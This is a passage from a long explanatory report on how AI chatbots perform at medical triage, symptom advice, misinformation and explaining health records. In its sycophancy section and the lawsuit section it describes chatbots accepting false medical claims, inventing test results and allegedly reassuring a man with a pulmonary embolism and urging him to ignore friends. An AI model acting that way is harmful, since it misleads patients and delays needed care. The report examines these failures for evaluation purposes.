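The team also checked a separate safety feature, a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. They tested seven scenarios in two versions each and collected 224 answers. The banner appeared with 41 of the answers and never appeared for ten of the 14 versions. For one patient, it appeared every time when the message described only symptoms but never when the message also included normal lab results, even though normal blood tests don't show whether someone is at risk of suicide.

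In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Nadkarni called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the counts better support "inconsistent". The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) to patients who had thought of a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) to patients who hadn't. A single scenario accounted for 23 of those 25. The more serious problem is that more than four in five answers overall had no banner.

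### Would a conversation have helped?

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the Mount Sinai study was a "misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in real situations. A spokesperson said in Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) that the company designed the product for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions. The study's prompt did not allow follow-up questions.

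Ramaswamy and colleagues argued the opposite to their reviewers. Real patients leave things out, they said, so a chatbot that fails with complete, well-organised information is unlikely to do better without it. Both arguments are plausible, but the study tested neither. A lack of information doesn't explain the asthma result well, though, because ChatGPT Health was given the measurements and still underestimated how urgently the patient needed care in 13 of 16 answers.

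OpenAI's objection also assumes that the chatbot would ask the right questions. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested this by giving 11 language models a patient's information in stages. At each stage, the correct response was to recommend self-care, a non-urgent appointment or urgent care, or to ask for more information first. When asking was correct, the models made it the main next step in only 19.0% of answers. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. Most often, the models recommended a non-urgent appointment straight away.

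The test may understate how often models ask questions, because it capped answers at roughly 225 words and some models put them last. Another language model also decided which action each answer recommended. Even so, the results suggest a longer conversation often won't fix a poor first answer unless the patient volunteers the missing fact.

### Forced letters and free text

Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney tested whether the required answer format had caused some of the errors. They used general-purpose models through the programming interface because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with opposing results.

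For the first, they used language models to write 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models answered the scenarios under the exam-style rules, and again when they were presented as ordinary patient messages with no required format. Accuracy was 63.6% under the exam-style rules and 70.1% with the ordinary messages.

The team then changed only the answer format of the asthma scenario and ran each model 25 times per format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care, the correct answer, in four runs, Gemini 3 Flash in six and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it in all 25 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats.

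For the second study, the team used the original 60 vignettes, without the added relatives and obstacles to care. A language model rewrote each one in a patient's voice while keeping all the facts, and a physician checked the results. Six models then answered in four formats:

| Wording | Answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
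| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time free text in a patient's voice, the format closest to real use, gave the worst results. Overall accuracy differed from that of the original prompt by only about two vignettes out of 60, but the difference on the emergency vignettes was much larger.

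Much of that larger difference seems to come from scoring. None of the free-text answers counted as under-triage recommended anything less urgent than C ("within 24 to 48 hours"). For the diabetes patient without lab results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no letter for "today", which falls between C and D ("now"). The two language models that converted this advice to a letter were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often chose C. When the six models had to choose a letter themselves in response to the same message, they chose D in all 12 runs.

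The cases also differed between the two studies. The diabetes patient in the first study had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting, while the patient in the original vignettes had only mild nausea. In the first study's asthma case, the models' free-text answers clearly recommended emergency care. In the original asthma vignette without measurements, they recommended being seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department, and the judges scored none of the 12 answers as D. Requiring the models to choose a letter therefore hid correct advice in one case and turned ambiguous advice into a correct answer in another. The first study's main comparison also removed the models' background instructions along with the answer format, so its overall gain can't be attributed to free text alone. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have dropped an earlier claim that natural conversation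 restores the models' performance.

Physicians may also disagree about the asthma patient. The Macquarie team's reviewing physician read two of the free-text answers to the emergency vignettes and judged same-day care appropriate and safe. One physician's opinion of two answers isn't enough to reject a standard based on guidelines, but it suggests that the case that accounts for most of the 52% is less clear-cut than a stroke.

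Neither study shows how ChatGPT Health performs with patients. The Macquarie team tested other models, without the product's own instructions and filters. ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same 60 unvaried vignettes, and the six models scored 81.8%, but this comparison covers only one of the 16 variations. All the tests also stopped after one answer, even though 60% of free-text answers in the second study made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked a question. A patient might check their ketones and leave for the hospital, or read "be seen today" and wait until morning. Testing what patients do requires real people, as in an Oxford University trial of older models.

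OpenAI has also replaced the model since January. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. If so, ChatGPT may now make fewer errors than the January rates suggest, but the announcement doesn't include results for the Mount Sinai vignettes.

### Psychiatric emergencies

A larger set of emergencies gave a much lower rate of under-triage. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues used 112 vignettes, 28 at each of four urgency levels, covering psychiatric problems such as suicidality, psychosis, eating disorders and drug withdrawal. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked them. The team ran the main test in late March 2026 and a second version in April, using the programming interface. The models got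 each case in a single message, typically more than 500 words long, with every fact needed to judge the urgency.

The models under-triaged the person in 23 of 415 answers about emergencies (5.5%), every time by recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The uncertainty range is wide (1.8% to 15.9%) because all 15 models answered the same 28 emergencies. Many of the 23 answers acknowledged that the person was deteriorating severely, but justified waiting because the person was not actively suicidal or violent. Similarly, in the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanations treated being able to speak in full sentences as a reason not to go to hospital. In both cases, the models seem to have given more weight to the absence of one well-known danger sign than to the signs that were present.

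Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 (97.1%) were too urgent. The models correctly judged 94.4% of emergencies, but only 19.6% of cases that needed assessment within a week. Some of the errors reflect disagreement among clinicians about how urgent the cases were. When the team asked 50 clinicians to rate the vignettes, two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time.

In the main test, the team told the models that the task was psychiatric triage and defined the four levels. This could have made the models more likely to identify emergencies, so in April the team removed the definitions and asked only for a one-sentence recommendation. The models still recognised 96.2% of emergencies, so the explicit framing doesn't explain the low rate of under-triage.

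The models' confidence ratings did little to show which answers were wrong. The models rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 that missed an emergency. ChatGPT Health's ratings were little better. It averaged 79.3% confidence when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and the difference disappeared when Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers to the same vignette. A user therefore can't tell from a confident tone or a stated percentage whether to trust advice to wait.

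The gap between 5.5% and 52% doesn't show that chatbots handle psychiatric emergencies better than physical ones, since the models, messages and cases all differed. OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that retrieves medical literature, did much better than ChatGPT Health on the same Mount Sinai cases. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) report that it under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, but none of those that included objective data. Both products' results depend on the same four emergency vignettes.

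### The price of missing fewer emergencies

A chatbot can miss fewer emergencies by getting better at telling urgent cases from the rest, or by recommending urgent care more readily. The second is much easier, but it increases over-triage.

Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms, and 50 of them have an emergency. A chatbot ranks everyone by apparent urgency, and the company decides how urgent a case must look before the chatbot recommends the emergency department. The ranking stays the same in every row of this invented example:

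| When the chatbot recommends hospital | Emergencies missed (of 50) | People sent unnecessarily (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the case looks very urgent | 10 | 19 |
| If it looks fairly urgent | 4 | 95 |
| If it looks possibly urgent | 1 | 285 |

Moving from the first row to the second catches six more emergencies but sends 76 more people to hospital unnecessarily, or about 13 for each extra emergency caught. Moving to the third row catches only three more emergencies and sends another 190 people to hospital unnecessarily, or about 63 for each. Catching the last few emergencies leads to more unnecessary hospital visits per emergency because these cases look most like harmless ones.

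Real models showed the same pattern in the psychiatric test. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, with a rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect trade-off). The 15 models ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in their cutoffs between levels. When Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted each model's cutoffs, accuracy improved and the models caught just as many emergencies. Some over-triage therefore seems avoidable, although the researchers tested the adjustment only on reworded versions of the same cases.

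A single instruction can also change how a model balances missing needed care against recommending unnecessary care. When Hua and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the share of cases in which it failed to recommend needed professional care fell from 23.3% to 5.5%. The share in which it recommended care unnecessarily, or before asking a question it should have asked, rose from 43.1% to 56.9%. The same instruction had the opposite effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, which missed needed care in more cases (17.8%, up from 6.2%) and recommended unnecessary or premature care in fewer (35.0%, down from 61.8%). A company therefore can't assume that telling a model to be "safe" will make it more cautious.

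Deciding how many unnecessary visits to accept for each emergency caught is partly a value judgment. A missed emergency can kill someone, but needless visits cost patients money, crowd emergency departments and may teach people to ignore the advice. A chatbot's usefulness also depends on what people would do without it. In the studies covered by *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, laypeople chose the right level of care in 47% to 62% of cases on average, and older language models in 58% to 70%. The studies used different cases, so the ranges are only roughly comparable, but they give little reason to think that people judge urgency better without a chatbot.

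In July, OpenAI reported success rates of about 99% on both counts, better than any row of the invented table. Moving the threshold alone could not raise both rates that high. Either the newer models are much better at telling emergencies from other cases than the models in the independent tests, or the company's test cases were easier to tell apart.

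## What goes wrong when people ask about their own symptoms

Someone who feels ill has to write the question and judge the reply, often without knowing which symptoms matter or which part of the reply to trust. In a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford, language models given all the facts of a case named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one about a third of the time, and did no better than people who used their usual sources.

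### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults. Doctors helped the researchers write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, one described a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to imagine facing a scenario at home, say what the condition might be and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

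The team randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use any source they liked, and most typed the symptoms into Google or another search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to each model. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

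| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The abstract of *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports that chatbot users did no better than the control group at naming the condition or choosing the level of care. They may have done worse at naming the condition. People who used search tools named it more than 40% of the time, and senior author Adam Mahdi called the difference between them and chatbot users statistically meaningful in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The team's summary says that people are "better off" with online searches or their own judgment. That goes further than the result for level of care, where chatbots neither helped nor clearly hurt, and that choice determines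 whether someone with a brain bleed gets to hospital.

The errors in the table's two columns also have different causes. For naming the condition, nearly all the loss in accuracy occurred in the exchange between the model and the person. For level of care, the models chose wrongly in 44% of cases even when given every fact, so a perfect conversation would still have left many people with bad advice. Danielle Bitterman, who studies patients' use of AI at Mass General Brigham, suggests that models learn mostly from textbooks and case reports, and much less from examples of the open-ended decision-making that doctors learn through experience.

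A calculation with invented numbers shows how a model with excellent medical knowledge can help so little. Suppose people mention the decisive facts in 60% of conversations, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and the person picks it out of the reply 60% of the time. Only 34% of people would identify the right condition (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6). If the model always named the right condition when given the decisive facts, this would rise to 36%. If the chatbot instead obtained those facts in 90% of conversations, it would rise to 51%.

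### Where the conversations failed

About half of the mistakes seemed to come from users, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Participants left out relevant symptoms or gave too little detail. One told a model about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones.

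It is harsh to call leaving out a relevant detail "user error", because people need some medical knowledge to recognize which details matter, such as that the location of pain helps distinguish gallstones from indigestion. Mahdi says people tend to give information gradually, whereas the models did best when they received it all at once. Andrew Bean, the lead author, argues that chatbots should ask users for the relevant details, as doctors do.

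An earlier test supports the same conclusion without relying on participants' behaviour. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes how Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 open-ended questions with information deliberately missing. Expert and lay graders both judged the response correct in only 31% of 94 cases. The two groups agreed just 34% of the time, so this is a rough measure of accuracy.

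Answers in the Oxford trial also changed with how participants worded their symptoms. Two participants were given the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in light. One wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised going to the emergency room. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room and over-the-counter painkillers.

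The word "suddenly" matters because an abrupt start is one of the main reasons doctors suspect a bleed, so GPT-4o was right to treat the two messages differently. Its advice to rest was still dangerous, because a bad headache with a stiff neck and light sensitivity can also mean meningitis. One question about how the headache began would have supplied the missing fact. The researchers saw similarly large changes in the advice when a participant mentioned a recent return from Saudi Arabia. A doctor might also change their mind on hearing that, but would usually ask about travel instead of waiting for the patient to mention it.

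Some participants received the right answer and didn't use it. The models often mixed good and poor recommendations in one reply, and people had trouble telling them apart. A physician can use a list that includes both "migraine" and "bleeding on the brain", but a layperson has to choose between the two, and the milder explanation is more common, more familiar and more welcome.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed these problems. Neither scores on multiple-choice medical questions nor simulations in which a program played the patient predicted how well people would do with a model. The simulations probably failed because the program described its symptoms better than real people do and read the replies more carefully.

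### Newer models and people with real symptoms

The three models were among the best available in late 2024 but are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had retired the OpenAI model used in the trial, that its current models answer health questions much better, and that they are roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. The last claim is the most relevant, but how often the current models ask depends on how often the old one did. If the old model asked in 5% of conversations, the current ones would still ask in only about 30%. In Hua and colleagues' test of 11 models, asking a question was the main next step in 19% of the answers where it should have been.

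Better medical knowledge alone wouldn't have changed the Oxford result for naming conditions much, because the models already scored 95% when given the full facts. They had more room to improve at judging what level of care was needed, and newer models may well be better at it.

Another limitation is that the scenarios were invented. Ethan Goh, who leads an AI evaluation network at Stanford University, points out that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own. Someone in pain can say exactly where it hurts and has good reason to read the reply closely, but they may also be frightened or hoping to hear that it's nothing. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

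*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a larger Google study with more favourable results, did use people's own symptoms. It invited US users of the Fitbit app to describe their symptoms to an experimental chatbot between June 2025 and April 2026, and randomly assigned 13,917 people to five versions of the chatbot. The basic version let the user lead the conversation, much as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked for more information, two with the standard questions that doctors learn to ask (when it started, where it is, what makes it worse) and two with questions the model generated.

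Participants could report their clinician's diagnosis, and the researchers counted a success if it was among the chatbot's five suggestions. On average, the four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate than the basic one. The success rate was 77.5% with standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own, a difference that could be due to chance. A chatbot can therefore conduct a useful interview without a medical script, but only if it is told to conduct one.

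The Google team also asked physicians to suggest diagnoses from the same conversations. Another physician, who didn't know who had written which list, ranked the chatbot's list first in more than half of 517 cases, compared with the third expected by chance. The chatbot's lists also contained the reported diagnosis more often. But the physicians had only the chatbot's conversations to work from and couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone, so this doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a visit to the doctor.

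The 70-odd per cent looks better than what an ordinary user would experience, for several reasons. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a diagnosis, and some had already seen a clinician when they described their symptoms, which may have made their descriptions more precise. More importantly, Breda and colleagues checked whether the right diagnosis was somewhere on the chatbot's list, whereas the Oxford team checked whether the person could name it afterwards. Everyone in the Google study used a chatbot, and the researchers didn't measure what people decided to do. The study is good evidence that chatbots should ask more questions, but it doesn't show whether their users then make better decisions than people who don't use a chatbot.

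Newer models also look less reliable in real conversations than in tests with fixed questions. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) drew on the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which contained 202,590 conversations on all subjects between December 2022 and February 2026. In all four countries, the share of health conversations that the researchers classed as high-risk rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. It then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The smaller "mini" models had higher rates than the full versions.

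Nobody assigned these users to models at random, so the rise doesn't prove that the models got worse. People may have brought more serious problems to ChatGPT as they came to trust it. But users are no safer if their questions get riskier as fast as the answers improve. The researchers also point out that the same advice can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another, and they want safeguards that consider the information the chatbot already has about its user.

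There is much less evidence on whether people follow the advice. The experiments covered by a September 2026 review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, mostly asked people what they intended to do and didn't observe what they did. People said they would be less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's, but they may act differently when they have no physician to ask.

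### When the question contains a mistake

A person can also give a chatbot false information. Someone who asks how much cold milk to drink for a bleeding gullet has assumed milk is a treatment. A good answer would correct the assumption, but a chatbot may simply suggest an amount.

In a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how often language models accept false medical claims. They gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. The press release from Mount Sinai, where the study's leaders work, gives lower totals of nine models and more than a million prompts. The false claims came from real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation added, health myths from social media, and 300 short patient cases that physicians had checked.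 The team presented each claim once in neutral wording and ten times with a flawed argument in its favour, such as circular reasoning or a hasty generalisation. They recorded whether the model accepted the claim and whether it pointed out the flaw.

The cold milk advice comes from one of the altered discharge notes. Several models treated it as ordinary medical guidance, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* Models accepted false claims more often in discharge notes than in social media posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Most of the flawed arguments made models less likely to accept a claim, perhaps because bad reasoning is a warning sign. Appeals to authority and "slippery slope" arguments made them more likely to accept it, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. Larger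 models generally accepted fewer false claims.

Casual language misled the models least, so someone who types a myth in their own words faces somewhat less risk. The risk is greater for someone who pastes in a hospital letter or connects their medical records, because models are least likely to catch a mistake in that kind of text. "My doctor told me to" is also an appeal to authority, and patients often misremember what their doctor said.

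Models go along with false claims for at least two reasons. First, a chatbot can't examine the patient, so it has to take most of what the user writes as fact, and usually that is right. A chatbot that disputed every discharge letter would be useless, and would sometimes talk people out of treatment they need. Second, developers train models to be helpful, and too much emphasis on this can lead a model to comply with a request based on false medical information. *When helpfulness backfires* examines this problem. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or please the user sycophancy, and it is especially dangerous when a user wants to hear that they don't need a doctor.

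### Disclaimers and advice to see a doctor

Companies often respond to concerns about wrong advice by saying that their chatbots tell people to see a professional. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots do this in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They used 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms. On July 5, 2025, they put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 through the programming interface. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse.

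The models gave more urgent advice for more urgent cases. A physician and a psychologist had rated 40 of the questions as high-urgency, and all but four of the four models' 160 answers to these questions clearly recommended seeing a professional. But that recommendation could be as mild as making an appointment with a GP. GPT-4o told people to seek care urgently in only 23 of its 227 answers, and two of those were for low-urgency questions, so it gave no urgent advice for at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency questions. Those answers were not all necessarily wrong, because some of the patients may have needed a prompt appointment rather than an emergency department.

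About a third of the questions described problems suitable for self-care, at least at first, but GPT-4o, Claude and Grok also told most of these people to see a professional. When nearly every answer includes this advice, it does little to help readers decide whether to go tonight, next week or not at all.

Reis and colleagues didn't assess whether the rest of each answer was correct, and a referral is weak evidence that it was. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o responded to symptoms of a possible brain bleed by advising rest in a dark room, then recommended seeing a healthcare professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. That answer counts as a referral on the scale Reis's team used. The team also used GPT-4o to classify all the answers, including GPT-4o's own, and its agreement with two physicians ranged from moderate to substantial.

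Evidence that disclaimers change behaviour is mixed. The Berlin team cites two earlier studies, one of which suggests that disclaimers alone have little effect on how people see or use the advice. In the other, people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. The wording probably matters, because a specific warning such as "a headache that starts suddenly needs emergency care" gives the reader a symptom to check for, which a general one such as "AI can make mistakes" does not.

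### What reports of harm can prove

The best-documented case of harm is a poisoning. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the patient's doctors in a peer-reviewed journal, describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

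A man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia, hallucinations and poor coordination, a condition called bromism. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered during a three-week hospital stay.

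The blood test establishes what poisoned him, but ChatGPT's part is less certain because the doctors never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and noted that it had probably mentioned bromide as a substitute for other purposes, such as cleaning, where it can replace chloride without the danger it poses in food. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, it included bromide and said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of service.

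Three lawsuits from 2026 make more serious claims, and all of them are still allegations:

- Scott Winters, a former pastor, is the Florida man who sued OpenAI over a pulmonary embolism. He filed the suit on July 22, also naming chief executive Sam Altman, and alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The complaint says that GPT-4o delayed his care for weeks, suggested medication and told him to ignore friends who urged him to get help, Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* reports. It reportedly told him that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail."
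- David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington, alleges that he ended up in hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He says it helped him choose medications, gave him doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.
- The parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

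OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. Winters's lawyers rely on chat logs, which the bromide doctors didn't have. If the logs are complete, they can show what the chatbot wrote and when, but not what Winters would have done without it. Someone who hopes to avoid the doctor may look for a chatbot that agrees, in which case both their reluctance and the chatbot's agreement contribute to the delay. The logs could still show that GPT-4o had enough information to recognise an emergency and failed to say so.

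These cases can't show how often chatbots cause harm. Calculating a rate would require counting all the injuries, including those nobody connects with a chatbot, and all the conversations that could have led to one. Doctors publish unusual cases, and lawyers bring cases they think they can win, so neither provides a representative sample. ChatGPT alone receives more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News. If one in ten million led to a serious injury (an invented rate), there would be about 1,460 such injuries a year, and the public might hear of only a few. It could hear of the same number if there were only ten injuries a year.

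The cases are more useful for deciding what researchers should test. Winters's lawyers describe months of conversations with a chatbot that adapted its reassurance to his faith, and Rosenthal describes advice on both drugs and doses. Tests that stop after a single answer can't show whether a chatbot becomes more agreeable over weeks of talking to the same person, or whether that person gradually stops asking anyone else.

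## How chatbots explain personal records, wearable data and risk scores

Many conversations in the Oxford trial went wrong because people left out important facts. A chatbot with access to someone's medical record may find some of those facts without asking. In one survey, 41% of US adults who had asked chatbots about health said they had uploaded personal medical information (cited in Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*).

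A Google study suggests that chatbots give more helpful answers when they can see a person's health record. Researchers paired 2,257 health questions with real, de-identified records. Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question without the record, with a short summary (demographics, conditions and medications), and with the full clinical notes, which averaged more than 10,000 words. Clinicians who could see the whole record rated the answers to a subset of 95 questions for helpfulness, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rose from 0.13 without the record to 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes. The full notes therefore added no measurable benefit over the summary, which a patient could type out in a few minutes. Ratings for safety and accuracy were already high without the record and did not change significantly.

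### From a record to a sentence

According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use data from Apple Health, its Android equivalent Health Connect, the patient portals of supported US hospitals, and the companies One Medical and Function Health. It copies the data before the user asks a question and may use them when they are relevant. Users can correct the medication list in their ChatGPT profile, but this doesn't change the hospital's record.

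Google has described what happens next in more detail. Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain the design of Insights explorer, an experimental chatbot that about 13,300 Fitbit users tried between October 2024 and February 2025. If someone asks whether their resting heart rate has gone up since spring, the system works in four steps:

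1. A language model identifies the measurement, the dates and the kind of calculation the question calls for.
2. The program fetches the matching data.
3. Ordinary code calculates averages, trends and unusual values. In a later version, the language model can also write new code, after seeing the layout of the data table and its first few rows.
4. The language model receives the results, along with Google's instructions, and writes the explanation.

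A risk score can reach the language model in a similar way. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained SensorFM, a model built on wearable data from five million people. Smaller prediction models use its output to estimate measures such as cardiovascular risk or insulin resistance, and the language model receives these estimates as text and explains them.

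The team had Gemini write three health summaries for each of 31 real people, one from wearable data alone, one with SensorFM's predictions and one with the true measurements. Four clinicians rated the summaries with predictions as more personalised and safer than those from wearable data alone. The summaries with predictions were not statistically worse than those with true measurements, but 31 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. The study's 1,860 ratings are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because they come from only four clinicians scoring 93 summaries on five questions.

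### Four faults that look the same on the screen

Suppose a 55-year-old woman asks about her risk of a heart attack. The answer can fail her in four ways:

- **The data are old or incomplete.** Her record still lists a blood-pressure drug that she stopped taking last year.
- **The score is poorly calibrated.** The formula gives 10% over ten years, but 15% of people like her have a heart attack in that time, perhaps because patients and treatments have changed since researchers built it.
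- **The explanation misstates the score.** The text turns 10% over ten years into 10% this year, or into "10% above average".
- **The advice does not follow.** The text gives the right figure, then tells her there is no point in discussing it with a doctor.

She would see a fluent paragraph in every case. Improving the language model's writing can't fix the first two faults, nor can better data fix the last two.

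As a hypothetical example, suppose the data are right for 95% of people, the risk score for 90% and the chatbot's explanation for 97%. If the three steps are independent, all of them are right for about 83% of people (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97), not counting any errors in the advice that follows. A perfect explanation would raise this only to 85.5%, while a perfect score would raise it to about 92%.

The 83% figure assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. That is doubtful here, because someone treated at several hospitals may have gaps in their record and also differ from the patients whose data were used to develop the score. All three steps would be right for 90% of people if the failures overlapped as much as possible and for 82% if they never overlapped, so 83% is close to the worst case for these three rates.

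### Old, missing and mismatched data

OpenAI warns in its July launch post that medications can stay on the list after the user stops taking them, and that some proprietary scores may not transfer from other apps. It tells users to check important details against the original source. According to its help page, a measure such as a sleep score may also be missing or "calculated differently". A user who asks why their sleep score fell could therefore get an explanation of a different number from the one their wearable shows.

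Sayres and colleagues found that timing was the most common problem when Gemini used records. An automated rater flagged timing problems in 2.79% of answers based on the short summary and 5.74% of those based on the full notes. Some answers treated discontinued drugs as current. In one case, a user asked about a laboratory culture taken in November, and Gemini explained it by pointing to an abscess and a course of antibiotics from August, which would have ended months earlier.

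Too little data caused a different problem. When a user asked about mammogram results and Gemini had only the summary of the record, its answer included made-up results. With the full record, it correctly answered that the results were missing. But longer records also contain more old events that the model can mistake for recent ones.

The format of medical records causes errors too. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) tested language models on records in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. A prescription in FHIR may contain only a link to a separate entry with the drug's name, and the models consistently failed to follow such links. In one set-up, OpenAI's o4-mini retrieved 43% of the relevant entries and answered 25% of questions correctly. o4-mini is now old, but FHIR still splits information this way.

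### A grade that nobody can check

In January 2026 a Washington Post columnist gave ChatGPT Health ten years of his Apple Watch data and asked it to grade his heart health (*I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It gave him an F, then a D after he connected his medical records. When he repeated the question, its grades ranged from F to B. Claude's grades ranged from C to B−. His doctor said his risk of a heart attack was very low, and the cardiologist Eric Topol called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless".

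Part of the problem was that ChatGPT relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max (the most oxygen a person can use during exercise), which independent researchers have found to be 13% too low on average. His resting heart rate readings also jumped whenever he bought a new watch, and ChatGPT treated the jumps as changes in his health. In some conversations it failed to keep track of his age and sex or to use his blood tests.

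The grade itself was a bigger problem, because nobody can test its calibration. Unlike a risk of 10% over ten years, an F doesn't specify an event, a period or a comparison group. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce such wide swings and was working on more stable answers. This was one user's experience of an early version, but making the grade more stable wouldn't make it easier to check.

Wearable data doesn't always improve a prediction, even with a proper prediction model. SensorFM, which uses wearable data, beat a model that used only demographic facts on 24 of 30 tasks but had no advantage on the other six.

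### When the text departs from the data

The largest of these tests on real wearable data is *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and the Korean university KAIST. It has 4,084 multiple-choice questions about 200 people, based on up to 500 days of daily measurements for each person. Some questions require a calculation, such as how long a reading took to recover, and others require a judgment about health. A program computed the correct answers. Each question has ten options, so guessing would score 10%.

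| Model | Calculation | Health judgment | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
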